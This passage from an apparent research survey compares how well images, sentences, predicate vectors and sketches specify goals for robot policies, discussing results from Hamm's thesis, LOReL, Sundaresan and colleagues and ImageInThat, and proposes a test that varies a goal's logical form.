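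| Move the block from inside the drawer to the top, then close the drawer | 100% | 35% | 35% | 0% | 15% |
| Push the cylinder, then open the drawer | 60% | 95% | 43% | 15% | 10% |
| Close the drawer, then push the cylinder | 60% | 90% | 68% | 72% | 50% |

Raw images had an average success rate of 76% and encoded images 73%, both well above every other kind of goal. Raw images did best on both tasks that involve lifting the block. On closing the drawer and then pushing the cylinder, sentences and predicate vectors did better than raw images but not better than encoded images.

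Sentences averaged 48% and predicate vectors 35%, even though Hamm generated both from the same facts and they describe the same goal set. The difference must therefore come from the encoding or from how well the policy learned to use it, not from expressiveness. The position grid, however, could not specify height precisely enough. Its cells are about 7 cm high, while the block had to end up within 1 cm of the right height.

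The training method also had large effects. Hamm first trained a policy on encoded images, then froze the part that handles the camera view and the robot's actions, and trained only the part that reads the new kind of goal. This keeps the comparison between sentences, vectors and grids fair, but it favors images over all three. When Hamm instead trained a policy on sentences from the start, success with whole-task goals rose from 45% to 56%.

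The choice of recordings mattered even more. Policies trained on recordings of whole skills, such as opening the drawer, reached an average of 51% at their best, while those trained on recordings cut in two reached 2%. Both groups used images encoded by the same encoder as goals, so their goals were equally expressive.

LOReL shows the same thing with sentences. When its developers left out the training examples that paired a sentence with an episode showing something else, its success rate on the same test sentences fell from 56% to 27%. That drop is about as large as LOReL's lead over LPIPS, so a gap of this size between two kinds of goal isn't by itself evidence that one kind can express more than the other.

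Sundaresan and colleagues tested whether a robot could stand cans and bottles upright. The policies given photographs or sketches tended to move the object to the right spot without turning it. The policy given language instructions did turn it upright but placed it less accurately. A photograph of an upright can shows its orientation, so the failure must have come from the encoder or the policy.

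The smaller differences in Hamm warrant caution. Each result comes from the saved version of a policy that did best on the test tasks themselves, and success on a task typically changed by about 15 percentage points from one saved version to the next. Only two image-trained policies served as starting points for the other kinds of goal.

A more basic reason the thesis can't settle the question of expressiveness is that its sentences and predicate vectors described the complete symbolic state of the scene, including facts that didn't matter for success. For "close the drawer", the goal also gave the block's location and the quarter of the table where the cylinder stood. If the block is always on the table, in the drawer or on top of the drawer, then the three block locations, two drawer states and four cylinder locations give 24 symbolic states. The drawer is closed in 12 of them, but the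 goal described only one. The sentences left out the arm and exact positions, but the thesis didn't use the main advantage of language, which is that a speaker can mention only what matters.

### Goals for single steps

Hamm also split the tasks into steps and gave the robot a new goal whenever it reached the previous one. Each skill had one goal at the middle level and two at the finest level, such as grasping the block and then putting it down.

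| Kind of goal | One goal for the task | One goal per skill | Two goals per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded image | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Encoded sentence | 48% | 58% | 52% |
| Predicate vector | 35% | 52% | 50% |
| Position grid | 37% | 50% | 34% |

Splitting the task lowered the success rate for image goals and raised it for the others. Most of the drop for images comes from the robot having to succeed twice. It reached a single-skill image goal 74% of the time when it started from the right scene, so it should reach two in a row about 0.74² = 55% of the time. The largest drop, from 95% to 15%, was on "push the cylinder, then open the drawer", because reaching the first image left the robot in a position from which it couldn't reach the second.

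Hamm thinks the other kinds of goal improved because the policy has trouble connecting one description of a whole task to what the camera sees. With one goal per skill, sentences slightly outperformed encoded images. But images did best with a single goal, reaching 73%, which was higher than sentences reached at any level.

The tasks here were short enough for the policy to pursue the final image directly, and each extra goal added another chance to fail. These results therefore do not contradict those of the world-model planners that needed intermediate images. How far ahead a policy can work does not determine which instructions an image can express.

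In Hamm's experiments, a sentence policy failed 9 of its 10 trials at pushing the cylinder and opening the drawer, but in 5 of those failures it had reached the state described in its goal. The simulator counted these as failures because its test of position was stricter than the description. The description only placed the cylinder in a quarter of the table, which probably allowed positions that the simulator didn't. An accurate picture would have shown where the cylinder had to go.

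### Exact placement

A picture's exactness is an advantage when a user wants one particular arrangement. Sundaresan and colleagues give the example of setting a table. The instruction "Put the utensils, the napkin, and the plate on the table" doesn't specify where each item goes, and a precise version would have to give distances in centimeters for every item. A photograph of a well-set table shows where everything goes, and so does a correctly generated image.

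In their trials, objects ended up closer to the target with sketches than with sentences on five of the six skills, and closer with photographs than with sentences on four. The measure favors pictures, however, because the target was one reference arrangement. A robot told to "move the apple near the orange" gets a worse score if it puts the apple on the opposite side of the orange from the reference, even though it has obeyed the instruction.

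The researchers also tested 15 scenes where they considered the language ambiguous. The average error was 8.03 pixels with sentences and 4.45 with sketches, and human raters gave the sketch policy scores more than twice as high for doing what the task required. Some scenes contained several oranges, and the instruction was to move an apple near an orange. That instruction is ambiguous only if the user has a particular orange in mind. Otherwise it means "any orange", which a sketch of one orange can't express.

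The language policy often picked up one of the objects named in the instruction and got no further, so its failures weren't simply a matter of choosing the wrong orange. Other scenes used instructions unlike those in the training data, such as "move left apple near orange", which identifies the apple, and "complete the rainbow". The low scores therefore partly reflect unfamiliar wording, which more training could fix.

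Pictures can also be easier for people to produce. In *ImageInThat*, Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to instruct a robot in four simulated kitchen tasks, such as sorting fruit and washing dishes. Each person gave instructions both by typing each step and by dragging objects around in an image of the kitchen, where each move added a new picture to a timeline.

| Average per task | Editing images | Typing |
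|---|---|---|
| Time | 111 seconds | 364 seconds |
| Errors of all kinds | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Missing steps | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| Confidence that a robot would understand (1 to 7) | 6.42 | 4.71 |

The difference in total errors was not statistically significant, but people left out significantly fewer steps when they edited images. Those who typed had to describe in words which of several similar objects they meant, or an exact position. They also had to remember where everything would be after each step, which one participant compared to "blindfolded chess".

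Mahadevan and colleagues describe their comparison as the best case for images and the worst case for text. Participants had to write a separate instruction for each object, so they couldn't type one rule such as "put all the fruit in the bowl". The images came in a series, so comparing each one with the previous one shows which object the user moved. The study therefore shows that people can quickly specify a sequence of definite moves with pictures, but it didn't test text instructions that use "any", "or" or "all".

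Even a definite move can be hard to show in an image. If someone drags an orange onto a bowl, the flat image doesn't show whether the orange should go inside. The full version of ImageInThat adds a written caption to each image to resolve such ambiguities, but the researchers removed the captions for the comparison with text.

They also gave picture sequences and data about the objects to the language model GPT-4o, which wrote code for a robot. On two simple tasks with apples and bowls, the code was right in all ten attempts. On a task that involved washing an orange, the code succeeded in eight of ten attempts, but in six attempts it also moved a second orange that should have stayed where it was. The pictures showed the second orange staying put, so the model had misread them.

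### A test that varies the logical form

None of these four studies varies only the logical form of the goal. LOReL's training labels sometimes joined two changes with "and", but each of the six simulated test tasks had a single condition. Success in Hamm's tasks depended on one condition or on two joined by "and". The NegaBench tests compared ordinary instructions with negated ones, but without goal images. The one disjunction in the DisCo RL experiments used exact coordinates.

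The small world could provide a cleaner test. Each of the following five goals is true in exactly 18 of its 54 states, so a robot is equally likely to satisfy any of them by chance. They also need similar amounts of work from a random starting state, if changing one attribute counts as one move:

| Goal | Form | Average moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Red block 1 in the bin | single condition | 0.67 |
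| Drawer closed and red block 1 not in it | negation | 0.83 |
| Red block 1 in the bin with the drawer closed, or on the table with the drawer open | disjunction | 0.67 |
| Drawer closed, with some but not all of the blocks in the bin | quantified | 0.83 |
| Both red blocks in the same place | relation | 0.67 |

All five goals are met when both red blocks are in the bin, the blue block is on the table and the drawer is closed. A photograph of this scene is therefore a correct example of each goal, and the experimenter can use it for all five. Sharing the photograph prevents the policy from learning an arbitrary association between one picture and "or" and another picture and "not".

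The experimenter could begin without a robot, by asking whether each of the 54 states satisfies each goal. That makes 270 yes-or-no judgments. The highest possible scores depend only on what the agent knows about the goal:

| What the agent has | Most judgments it can get right |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it always answers no | 180 (67%) |
| The photograph, which it requires an exact copy of | 185 (69%) |
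| The photograph, with the best possible fixed reading | 212 (79%) |
| The photograph and the best mask for each goal | 231 (86%) |
| A sentence or formula for each goal | 270 (100%) |

The limit of 212 holds for any encoder and any amount of training. An agent with only the photograph can't tell which of the five goals the user means, so it has to give the same answer about a state for all of them. It makes the fewest mistakes, 58, by accepting the 10 states in which at least three goals are met and rejecting the other 44.

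To measure the effect of the encoder, the experimenter would repeat these questions with trained success tests that judge each scene only from camera images. Each kind of goal would get the same recorded scenes, the same number of labelled examples and a network of the same size. If the test that receives sentences gets only 200 judgments right, the missing 70 are due to its encoder or its training, because the sentences contain enough information to judge those cases correctly.

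The last part would use the robot. One version of the policy should receive the true goal set as its reward, as an "oracle" in the LOReL experiments used the true reward to show how well the planner could do. If this version fails, the problem is control. The other versions would attempt the same goals from the same starting scenes, but would receive photographs, masked photographs or sentences instead.

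In ordinary trials, the robot given the photograph could do as well as the one given sentences, since copying the photograph satisfies every goal. The experimenter should therefore add trials in which the robot can't reach the pictured scene. Suppose red block 1 is stuck to the table, which makes the first goal impossible but leaves the other four achievable. The closest the robot can get to the photograph is to put red block 2 in the bin, leave the blue block on the table and close the drawer. This satisfies the negation and the quantified goal but fails the disjunction, which now requires an open drawer, and the relation, which requires red block 2 to be on the table too.

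The robot given sentences should achieve all four goals if it understands them. If it also fails the disjunction and the relation, while the robot with the true reward succeeds at both, then it hasn't learned what those sentences mean. More training might fix that, but it wouldn't help the robot with the photograph, because the user would have given that robot the same picture for all four goals.
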